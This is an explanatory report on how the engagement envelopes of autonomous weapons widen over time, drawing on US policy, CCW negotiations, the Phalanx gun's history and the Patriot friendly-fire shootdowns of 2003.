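# How the engagement envelopes of autonomous weapons widen once the systems prove useful

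## What an engagement envelope is and how it can widen

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on, with no need for an operator to do anything more. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call this the most cited definition. Some of the weapons it covers are decades old. Warships carry close-in guns that fire on approaching missiles by themselves, tanks carry active protection systems that do the same to rockets, and certain drones circle over an area until their sensors detect a target. Such weapons can use AI but do not have to.

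An autonomous weapon's engagement envelope is the set of targets, places, times and conditions for which armed forces allow it to select and attack without a person deciding on each shot. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), armed forces generally use these weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. Most operate where there are no civilians, or behind barriers that keep civilians out. Many stay in one place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them live and can step in.

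The ICRC also sees target types and situations of use broadening, and warns that this could erode the existing limits. There are sound reasons for some of the broadening. A gun that has protected a ship for years might protect a barracks too, and a crew that has to approve every shot may be too slow to stop a rocket that lands seconds after it appears. Success adds to the pressure, because people seek wider uses for weapons that work. The worry is mostly about autonomy creep, in which the limits move, often in small steps, without anyone treating a step as a decision about the whole.

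### Five dimensions

An envelope has five dimensions: the class of target, the place, the duration, the conditions and the role of the human operator.

The class of target is perhaps the trickiest of these, though it sounds the simplest. A commander thinks of "enemy rockets", but the weapon works from what the ICRC calls a target profile, a generalised pattern of sensor readings such as a shape, a radar or infrared signature, a speed or a direction of travel. Anything that fits the profile counts as a target, whether or not the commander would have called it a rocket.

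Place covers both the location and the kind of site, since what lies behind a gun's target is very different on the open ocean and beside a town. Duration is how long the weapon may search for targets after someone switches it on. The Pentagon requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intend, or else to break off or get further input from the operator. Conditions include light, weather and jamming, which is radio interference that cuts the link between a drone and its operator or blocks satellite navigation. They also include other people and aircraft nearby, such as friendly aircraft, airliners or farmers in a field. The human role ranges from choosing every target, to watching and being ready to stop the weapon, to no involvement.

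Diplomats and lawyers have listed much the same dimensions. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to limit the types of target, the duration, scale and geographic scope of operation and the situations of use, and to require effective human supervision. States have been negotiating over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. A December 2025 draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), listed types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements as things for states to restrict. The number of engagements is not one of the five dimensions, but duration largely covers it, because a weapon that runs for longer can fire more often. The group adopted a final set of elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair reported to the preparatory committee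 for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced deletions and large changes at the last minute.

### When a person fixes the target

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous even if it can track, identify and rank objects, time the shot and steer itself over the last stretch to the target (terminal guidance), as long as a person chooses the target.

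The definitions classify a weapon by who selects the target. A pilot who fires a guided missile at a particular tank cannot, with many types, call it back, but the missile is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target before launch. A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode fires on targets that meet preset criteria unless a person stops it. Its crew may switch on this mode hours before any missile comes within radar range, and they watch the screen throughout and can halt the gun at any time. The gun's crew have more control over the last few seconds than the pilot has, but the gun is classed as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon because the crew had only a description of a target, and no particular target, when they switched it to automatic.

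Some missiles can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how crews use them. A lock-on-after-launch missile leaves the aircraft before its seeker switches on and finds a target. The Pentagon counts it as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the targets they selected are the only ones in the seeker's view when it switches on. If the crew fire the same missile into a valley that may or may not contain tanks, the missile selects the target.

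A person's choice of target can also become less specific as time passes. Under the directive, a "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A category such as all tanks of a certain model would not qualify. The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* considers a brigade that launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The present definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If they may, an attack that began as semi-autonomous becomes nearly autonomous in mid-flight.

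In other cases the human role is a matter of policy. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril that could, by some measures, carry out a whole attack alone. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the final call to engage or abort. The drone's users could therefore widen its envelope a long way without new engineering. As Hepworth and colleagues note, most of the literature now treats autonomy as a spectrum, though anyone who writes approval rules has to choose a cutoff.

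The US definition of an autonomous weapon may still change. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) announced an order for an updated directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the deadline as 90 days from 5 June 2026 and argues for extending the definition to the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them.

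### Four ways of widening

People can widen an envelope by changing a setting, switching to a more automatic mode, updating the software, or using an unchanged weapon somewhere new.

Changing a weapon's settings is the most obvious way to widen its envelope. A crew can lower the minimum speed at which their gun treats an object as a threat, or open up another sector of the sky, which brings more objects inside the envelope. A change of mode keeps the same criteria but changes the human role. For example, the gun may fire unless the operator objects, instead of waiting for the operator to press a button for each shot. A software update can add a whole class of target. It can also unintentionally change how the weapon behaves towards existing classes, particularly where a trained image-recognition model identifies targets. The Pentagon therefore calls for further tests after a change, to confirm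 that critical safety features still work.

Each of these leaves evidence for a later investigator, such as a log entry, a switch position or a version number, but moving the weapon leaves no technical trace. An engineer who compared the gun before and after the move would find the same parts, settings, mode and code, and could reasonably report that nothing had changed. The surroundings can also change while the gun stays in place, as when airliners begin to use a route above the base, displaced families settle along the fence, or the enemy starts jamming.

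US policy requires some autonomous weapons to pass senior review (approval by top defence officials) before they are fielded. The reviewers must verify that a monitoring regime is in place to detect changes in the weapon's environment, data inputs and use. This monitoring only helps if someone watches the weapon's surroundings, because inspecting the weapon itself will not reveal changes there.

### A worked example

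In a hypothetical example, an army has approved a base-defense gun for use against one class of target, small drones, at one kind of site, desert outposts. The gun may operate by day or night, but only when nobody is jamming. That makes 1 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 combinations of conditions.

The gun does well, and over a few years its users make six requests, each for a single addition. They want it to engage rockets, and later mortar shells. They want to place it at airfields, at ports and at bases on the edge of towns. Finally, they want to keep it running under jamming.

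| Envelope after each step | Target classes | Kinds of site | Day and night | Without or with jamming | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original approval | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Rockets | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Mortar shells | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Airfields | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Ports | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Bases near towns | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 24 |
| Jamming | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 48 |

Six additions have turned 2 combinations into 48, because the dimensions multiply. The number of combinations each addition creates therefore depends on what officials have already approved. Approval for jamming adds 24 combinations when it comes last, but would have added 2 if it had come first. An official who reads only the request cannot tell how many combinations it would add.

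Suppose the army does test every addition, but changes only one condition of the original approval at a time. For example, it tests the gun against rockets at a desert outpost, drones at a port, and drones in the desert under jamming, always by day and by night. Each of the six additions then brings 2 new combinations, so with the original 2 the army has tested 14. It has not tested the other 34, which include mortar shells over a town at night under jamming.

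Many of the 34 may be redundant. Daylight makes little difference to a gun that finds its targets by radar, for example, so one test could cover both day and night. That is a good argument where someone has checked it. But the count also leaves things out: it ignores weather and duration, treats all towns as the same, and assumes that the human role doesn't change. If users can also choose between approving each shot and automatic mode, the 48 combinations become 96. How many trials each combination would need is a separate and harder problem.

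### Envelope expansion in flight testing

Aircraft engineers deliberately widened envelopes long before autonomous weapons became a concern. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads (the forces that a tight turn puts on the airframe) within which it can fly safely. A new type starts with a small part of the range its designers hope for, and the test team extends it flight by flight in a process called envelope expansion.

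Before each flight, the engineers predict how the aircraft will behave slightly beyond the points they have already cleared. The pilot flies to the new point and holds it while instruments record the response. The engineers clear the next point only if the measurements agree well enough with the prediction. The classic reason for this care is flutter, a vibration that can draw energy from the airflow until it tears a wing off. At each new speed, the crew shake the structure and measure how quickly the shaking dies away. If it dies away more slowly than the engineers predicted, they stop there and work out why.

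The procedure only partly carries over to weapons. Speed is continuous, so a team can go ten knots faster and learn something about the next ten, but there is no comparably small step from a desert outpost to a base beside a town. An enemy, unlike the air, also changes its behaviour to defeat the test. Waiting can be dangerous in war too, since a gun that holds its fire because nobody has yet cleared it for use under jamming may let through a drone that kills the people it was protecting. The directive makes some allowance for this, as its definition of failure rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging any target.

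Still, flight testers always have a measurement from the last step when they approve the next one, and the people who widen a weapon's envelope may not. A gun's hundred successes against drones in the desert are much better evidence about similar attacks than about rockets over a port, although a commander who needs the port defended may take them as proof that the gun will work there. So for any weapon whose envelope has widened, readers need to know what pushed the limits outward, who approved the new ones, and what, if anything, the users tested again before they relied on it.

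## Phalanx, from the last defence of a ship to the defence of bases on land

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that has protected warships since 1980. It needs little from the ship besides electric power and cooling water. The US Navy bought it to shoot down anti-ship missiles that had got past a ship's longer-range defences. Since then its users have added boats, helicopters, rockets, mortar shells and drones to its targets, and have put it on trailers to defend army bases. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the gun was so successful that the Navy adapted it for extra roles. Kunstmann writes for the Navy centre at Dahlgren, Virginia, that helps test the gun.

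### How the gun works in automatic mode

The Phalanx searches for threats, ranks them and aims from a single mounting, whereas most ships divide these air-defence jobs among several systems. According to *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, the gun does everything from search and threat evaluation to firing, kill assessment and cease-fire without help from the rest of the ship.

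A search radar under the dome measures the bearing, range, speed, heading and height of objects around the ship. The computer discards anything that is moving away. If an object is not heading straight for the ship, the computer works out whether it could still turn and hit the ship. The object's speed must also lie between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust within limits. Anything that passes these tests is a target. The target profile therefore describes only an object's motion, not who owns it.

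At about 4.5 nautical miles (8 km) the mounting turns towards the target, and a second radar with a narrower, more precise view takes over. The gun opens fire at about one nautical mile, at up to 75 shells a second in the later versions. The radar follows the outgoing shells as well as the target, and the computer adjusts the aim continuously to close the gap between them. The computer then assesses whether the target is still a threat, and the gun stops or keeps firing.

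Manual mode works the same way until firing, when the computer recommends a shot and an operator has to press the button.

### The argument from reaction time

Navies accepted automatic fire because there is almost no time to decide once a missile is this close. The table shows how long various objects take to cover one nautical mile, roughly the distance at which the gun opens fire.

| Object | Speed | Time to cover one nautical mile |
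|---|---|---|
| Supersonic anti-ship missile | 0.5 to 1 mile a second | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Houthi cruise missile | about 1,100 km/h | 6 seconds |
| Attack aircraft | 340 knots | 11 seconds |
| Slow drone (assumed speed) | 100 knots | 36 seconds |
| Very fast boat | 80 knots | 45 seconds |

The supersonic speeds come from Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*. The figure for the cruise missiles of the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, comes from Tollast (2024), *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*. If an operator in manual mode takes three seconds to check the screen and press the button, the gun loses half its firing time against the Houthi missile, or about 225 shells, and never fires at a supersonic one.

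In May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had very little time to respond. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, they radioed the pilot a second warning at about 21:08 and put the Phalanx in standby, a mode in which it does not fire. The first missile hit at 21:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later. Automatic mode might have protected the ship, but the United States was not a party to the war between Iran and Iraq, the crew did not expect an attack, and leaving the gun on automatic in a busy gulf would also have been risky.

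The argument is strong for fast missiles but weaker for slower targets. In 45 seconds an operator can look at a boat through a camera and perhaps ask someone about it. The argument also applies only to the last button press, because the crew have time beforehand to check for friendly ships and aircraft and decide whether to switch on automatic mode.

### Accidents at sea

Three accidents happened when friendly ships or aircraft were nearby. On 13 October 1989, the USS El Paso's Phalanx hit a target drone in an exercise off the US East Coast. The gun fired again at the falling wreck, and shells hit the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer.

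On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces on a Kuwaiti island, with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles away. Missouri launched chaff, a radar-reflecting decoy against missiles, and Jarrett's Phalanx, which was in automatic mode, fired a burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four shells hit the battleship, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. The shells had lost most of their energy by then, and all but one bounced off. The other went through a thin bulkhead and a guest berth but hurt nobody.

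The accounts disagree about when the accident happened. The Department of Defense places it during a real attack, in which the Iraqis fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at the ships. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* confirms that this attack took place and that the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot the missile down. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the accident later that day, after HMS Gloucester had left. In this version, another British destroyer saw smoke from a fire ashore and wrongly warned of a missile, Missouri launched its chaff in response, and there was no missile for Jarrett's gun to stop.

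The cause is also uncertain. The Department of Defense writes that the gun "malfunctioned" but does not identify a fault. A drifting cloud of chaff should fail the speed test, which suggests a malfunction. But chaff is designed to fool radars, and the gun relied on radar alone. In either case, the crew had automatic mode on while a friendly ship was launching decoys, and the shells continued past the decoys to the battleship.

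On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practising with its Phalanx during RIMPAC, a multinational exercise in the Pacific, when the gun shot down a US Navy A-6E Intruder that was towing a target. Both aviators ejected, and Yugiri's crew picked them up. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that a Japanese navy official initially suspected a mechanical problem. The two countries halted live firing until investigators had finished. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that Japan's Defense Agency then blamed the gunnery officer for ordering fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain for failing to notice the mistake.

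The length of the tow cable affects how much blame the officers deserve. *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* (Newdick, 2021) reports it as 2.5 miles according to US officials and 100 metres according to a Japanese official. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, the target would have been 23 seconds behind it on the longer cable and about half a second behind on the shorter one. With the shorter cable, hardly anyone could have timed the order safely.

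An officer on Yugiri consented to firing and chose the moment, but this did not prevent the accident because the gun locked on to the wrong one of two objects.

### Block 1B: boats, helicopters and more human control

The Navy has changed the Phalanx in stages called blocks. Block 1, from 1988, let the gun search and fire at steeper angles, so it could engage missiles diving from high altitude. Block 1A had a better computer for engaging targets that manoeuvre. These changes let the gun stop missiles in more conditions but did not add a new class of target.

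Block 1B, from 1999, extended Phalanx to new kinds of target because the Navy now expected to fight close to shore, where the threats included small boats and hovering helicopters. Engineers mounted an infrared camera on the side of the gun and added a video tracker, so that an operator could find such targets by day or night.

The Navy also increased the human role. An archived U.S. Navy fact file from 2004 describes the Phalanx as automatic against missiles and aircraft, but calls Block 1B a "man-in-the-loop" system against small fast boats, helicopters, small "terrorist aircraft" and surface mines. Block 1B is the clearest case in the gun's history of an upgrade that added both targets and human control. Boats and helicopters are slow enough for a person to have time to decide. They are also harder to tell apart from harmless traffic, since a small boat may well belong to a fisherman,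 while few civilian objects fly low over the water towards a warship at 1,100 km/h.

The Navy introduced Block 1B as an upgrade to a gun it already had, as it had done with the earlier blocks. It ran a service evaluation aboard the frigate USS Underwood in 1999, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. The original gun had its operational tests aboard USS Bigelow in 1977 and beat its specifications for maintenance and reliability, which have little to do with whether a gun picks the right target.

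More is public about the range of test targets. In slides from 2007, the manufacturer, Raytheon, lists sea-skimming and diving missiles, a jet, a helicopter releasing flares, an inflatable boat, boats at up to 80 knots, and a drone. The range is wide, but the list comes from the company that sells the gun and does not include the number of misses. It also doesn't show how often an operator would mistake a harmless boat for a hostile one, which is the error that matters most once a person decides whether to fire.

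### The land version: rockets and mortars

In 2004 insurgents in Iraq were regularly firing rockets and mortars at American bases, and the US Army had no weapon that could shoot down a shell in flight. In May it asked for a defence it could field quickly. The Navy's Phalanx gun already hit small, fast objects on a predictable course, and incoming shells are also small, fast and predictable. The Army's programme, Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar (C-RAM), put the Phalanx on a trailer with a generator.

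According to the Army's handbook *Weapon Systems 2011*, the Army validated the operational needs statement, an urgent equipment request from the field, between July and September 2004. A proof-of-concept test followed in November. The validation test ran from early 2005 into the April–June quarter, when the Army also began to field the guns. NavWeaps dates the arrival of the first two in Iraq to May 2005, a year after the request, so deployment closely followed the validation test or overlapped with it.

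There was a good case for hurrying, because shells were landing on people who had no other protection, and a gun that missed half the shells would still have saved lives. But the gun's users had also changed two dimensions of its envelope at once, the type of target and the location.

Much of the engineering dealt with where the shells would land. At sea, a shell that misses its target usually falls into the water, though some have hit another ship, the Missouri. Over a base, it falls on soldiers or the neighbouring town. Raytheon warned in its slides that the Navy's standard penetrator round, a solid dart, could be lethal there. The land version fires an explosive shell that destroys itself in the air if it misses. The fragments still fall, but they are much less dangerous than the dart.

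Friendly helicopters and transport aircraft also fly above a base. The Army's handbook lists an air-defence command network and the Sentinel surveillance radar among the systems that C-RAM depends on. With these, the crew can see aircraft and incoming shells on a shared picture, and may learn of a shell well before the gun's own radar detects it.

It is less clear whether the land version added human control. According to Raytheon's slides, it can run with a person in the loop, autonomously, or integrated with other systems. Raytheon's *Land-Based Phalanx Weapon System* (2006), a sales brochure, describes a manual override. So the gun kept its automatic mode on land, and any requirement for consent before each shot would have been an Army rule. Such a rule would make sense, because a mortar shell can stay in the air for 20 seconds or more, and an operator with early warning could use that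 time to check for aircraft. But a commander can relax the rule without changing the gun.

In both cases the service that would use the gun authorised the wider envelope, the Navy through an upgrade and the Army through an urgent request. The Pentagon did not yet require senior review, and the requirement it has since adopted exempts most supervised defensive systems of this kind.

### Drones

Drones came into the envelope gradually. The Navy's 2004 fact file does not mention them by name, but by 2007 Raytheon's test targets included one. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) lists unmanned aerial systems beside boats and helicopters as targets for Block 1B. The gun was still called Block 1B, although the Navy had fitted a better radar and heavier ammunition. None of these documents records a decision to approve drones as a class.

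Drones vary widely in speed. According to the 2021 fact file, the Phalanx engages missiles and "high speed aircraft" automatically and uses the camera for other threats. A jet-powered drone could presumably count as a high speed aircraft, and a propeller-driven one as one of the other threats. The human role would then depend on the drone's speed and on the minimum speed the crew had set.

The Navy continues to invest in this role. Military Aerospace's *RTX Raytheon to upgrade shipboard air defense gun with infrared sensors* describes a $205.1 million order, announced in September 2025, for Block 1B upgrades that make the gun more effective against drones, fast attack boats and low-flying aircraft. The US fleet and 24 allied fleets are due to have the upgraded guns by 2029.

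### The Gravely interception and later combat

On the night of 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile that the Houthis had fired towards the Red Sea. The statement by CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, does not name the weapon, but a senior defence official confirmed that it was the Phalanx, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). In earlier attacks, American destroyers had stopped such missiles eight miles or more away, as CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* reported. This was the first time in the campaign that a ship had needed the gun.

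The official would not say why the outer defences had not stopped the missile, which was about six seconds from the ship at 1,100 km/h. With so little time, a crew would understandably want an automatic gun and be reluctant to require a button press before it fired. The published reports do not establish which mode the gun was in, though manual mode seems very unlikely. Still, this was one missile, at night and over open water, which is almost exactly the situation for which the Navy bought the gun in the 1970s.

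Attacks have since become more frequent. Bahtic (2026), in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*, reports that USS Spruance destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles on a deployment that included the war with Iran. The count is for the whole ship, which carries weapons besides the Phalanx, so it is better evidence of the threat than of the gun's performance.

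Sites on land still face attack from the air. Air defences at the US consulate in Erbil, in northern Iraq, shot down four drones on 21 July 2026, according to a Kurdish security source cited in Xinhua's *4 drones shot down near U.S. consulate in Iraq's Erbil* (2026). The source did not name the weapon. Earlier that day the city's international airport had suspended flights because of a wave of drone attacks, and it reopened shortly afterwards. Any defence there that fires automatically has to operate in airspace that airliners also use.

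## Patriot in 2003 and automatic fire in a crowded sky

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where two soldiers watch screens. It can hit targets much farther away than the Phalanx can. The Army fielded it in 1984 against aircraft. Like the Phalanx, it later gained new targets, with upgrades from 1988 to stop short-range ballistic missiles as well. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft.

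### The reputation from 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, television viewers watched Patriot interceptors explode near Iraqi Scud missiles, and newscasters called the system a "Scud buster". The Army first said that Patriots had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds they engaged. It later lowered the claim to 24 destroyed warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

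In *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported strong evidence of a destroyed target, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for about 9% of engagements. For another 16% it had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. It had neither kind of evidence for the remaining three-quarters. Earlier that year, GAO had told Congress that two principal documents did not support the project manager's claim of 70% success.

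The Army had not collected the data needed to establish how often Patriot hit its targets, and a lack of evidence for a hit did not prove a miss. One critic, a professor, argued from television footage that Patriots had not destroyed a single Scud warhead, but experts told GAO (1992) that such videos were not a reliable way to count hits. Nobody knew in 1992 how well Patriot had worked, but the Army went on to rely on it as if it had worked very well.

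The worst Patriot failure of the 1991 Gulf War happened after a battery had been left running too long. In the last days of fighting, a Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The battery there had been running for over 100 hours, and according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a software error that grew with running time made the radar look for the Scud in the wrong place. Army officials had learned of some loss of accuracy from Israeli data two weeks before. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts that specialists had written a patch but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Nobody had approved the longer running time, which came about because the crews left the system on.

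### Automatic mode and the classification of tracks

Patriot has an automatic mode like the Phalanx's, and a semi-automatic mode in which an operator has to authorise each launch. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the contractor adapted the logic of automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He sees this as a problem because Patriot works at lower altitudes, where tracks are more cluttered and ambiguous. Early studies, some of them his own, suggested that Patriot's rules handled unusual situations badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

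Scud attacks in 1991 led Patriot crews to switch to automatic mode. A missile travelling at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second, so a crew that detects one 60 km away has about a minute to respond. Hawley accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too fast and too complicated for a person to run directly. The Army kept using automatic mode after the war, and Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, without effect. No one seems to have decided to reverse the original guidance as a whole. The Army had a new kind of target that needed automatic mode, a war that appeared to vindicate it, and a growing habit of leaving it on.

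Patriot's computer has to classify an object before the system can fire at it. The radar follows each object as a track, and the computer compares the track's flight profile with stored criteria for various threats, including anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own signal. The system also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. Missiles have no transponder, so the lack of a reply counts towards a hostile classification. The computer then displays a symbol on the operators' screens. If they have time, the operators can press a tab to see more detail, including the track's speed.

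According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's assigned role in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no air defence role, though batteries could fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The envelope officially excluded aircraft, but in practice it included any aircraft that the computer classified as a missile.

The Army had reason to expect such mistakes. According to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, a 1996 Pentagon report described "very high" levels of fratricide (attacks on one's own or allied forces) in tests in the early 1990s. In exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, crews with simulated missiles again engaged friendly aircraft, on one occasion all four F-16s in a formation. Ding adds that operational testers had identified the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army fielded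 the system without correcting the fault or covering it in training.

### The Tornado, 23 March

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. (Some accounts give the date as 22 March, which it still was in London.) The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died instantly.

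According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their system displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track and got no IFF reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

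Programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide rather than those Iraq was likely to have, and the criteria were so broad that a jet descending towards its own base met them. The Tornado's encrypted IFF was faulty, probably because it had lost power, and the airmen did not know. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the sky.

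By the ministry's account, a person decided to fire, but this made little difference because the crew had hardly any information except the computer's classification and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The British board of inquiry thought a short delay would probably have prevented the shootdown, since the computer would have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. US military investigators found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

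### The F-16, 24 March

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq. The pilot believed an enemy missile site was targeting him and fired an anti-radiation missile. The missile damaged the radar but caused no casualties, according to a military briefing reported in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who was with the battery, told CBS News that everyone there thought Iraqi mortars were hitting them. It is unclear how the computer had classified the F-16. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that the crew had already taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launchers on automatic. If that is right, nobody was at the screens to notice the mistake, but the site is a weak source and the claim needs better support. The F-16 pilot made the same error as the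 Patriot crew that had shot down the Tornado the day before. He had a few seconds, a warning signal that fitted an enemy weapon, and a good reason to shoot first.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. According to Hawley, the commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. The fix was sensible for one made in a hurry, but it meant that the routine order to make launchers ready now amounted to an order to fire at whatever the computer had already classified as a missile.

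Just after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from a mission near Karbala. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile heading for its own position. The reports made all three crews more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which drew on a US Central Command summary. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, according to the summary.

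Hawley gives a different account of the order, in which the officer directing the battle at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the battery should prepare. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), which draws on Army sources, also describes an order to bring up the launchers, followed by an automatic launch before anyone could check the track's speed. The missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns.

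Accounts also differ on what was on the screens. According to Central Command, operators mistook the jet for a missile. According to Hawley, there was no missile, only a false track caused by radar interference. The Patriot interceptor then switched on its own seeker, which locked on to the F/A-18 because it happened to be nearby. Ding describes how Patriot radars could generate false missile tracks when they stood close together and followed the same aircraft, so both accounts may be partly right. The events are nearly impossible to reconstruct because the battalion's data recorders were not working.

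White's companion in the other F/A-18 was nearly shot down too. About 100 miles to the south, the symbol for that jet changed from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile, and the crew of another battery received an order to launch. They were farther from the supposed target and had more time, so they checked the flight data first and held their fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White had fifteen ballistic missiles on its screen at once and no contact with the command centre. Its crew had authority to fire but chose not to because they no longer trusted the system.

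### Crews trained to trust the system

The Defense Science Board's task force met from August 2003 to June 2004. It found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that the air defence systems did not share information well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews who trusted the software, was, it found, designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, there were nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, among some 41,000 coalition sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control through changes to software, displays and training.

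In 2004 an Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can. People are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and they lose the skills they would need to take over. The Army had made the problem worse by reducing crews' experience and training after 1991. Training before the 2003 war consisted largely of rote drills, in which crews succeeded by completing the procedure. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the rules require of the operator.

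The two shootdowns therefore illustrate the crews' dependence on the computer's classification more than the effect of switching to automatic mode. People fired on the Tornado, while the system probably fired on the F/A-18 itself. The classification was wrong both times, and the people in charge lacked the combination of time, data and habit of doubt that allowed another crew to spare a second F/A-18.

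### A small error rate among many friendly aircraft

Even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Suppose there are 1,000 friendly tracks for every hostile missile, and the computer mistakes a friendly track for a missile 0.1% of the time. It will then produce, on average, one false target for each real one. If it also recognises every real missile, half of the missile symbols on the screen will be false.

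| Friendly tracks per hostile missile | False targets per real one | Chance that a missile symbol is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 4,500 | 4.5 | 18% |

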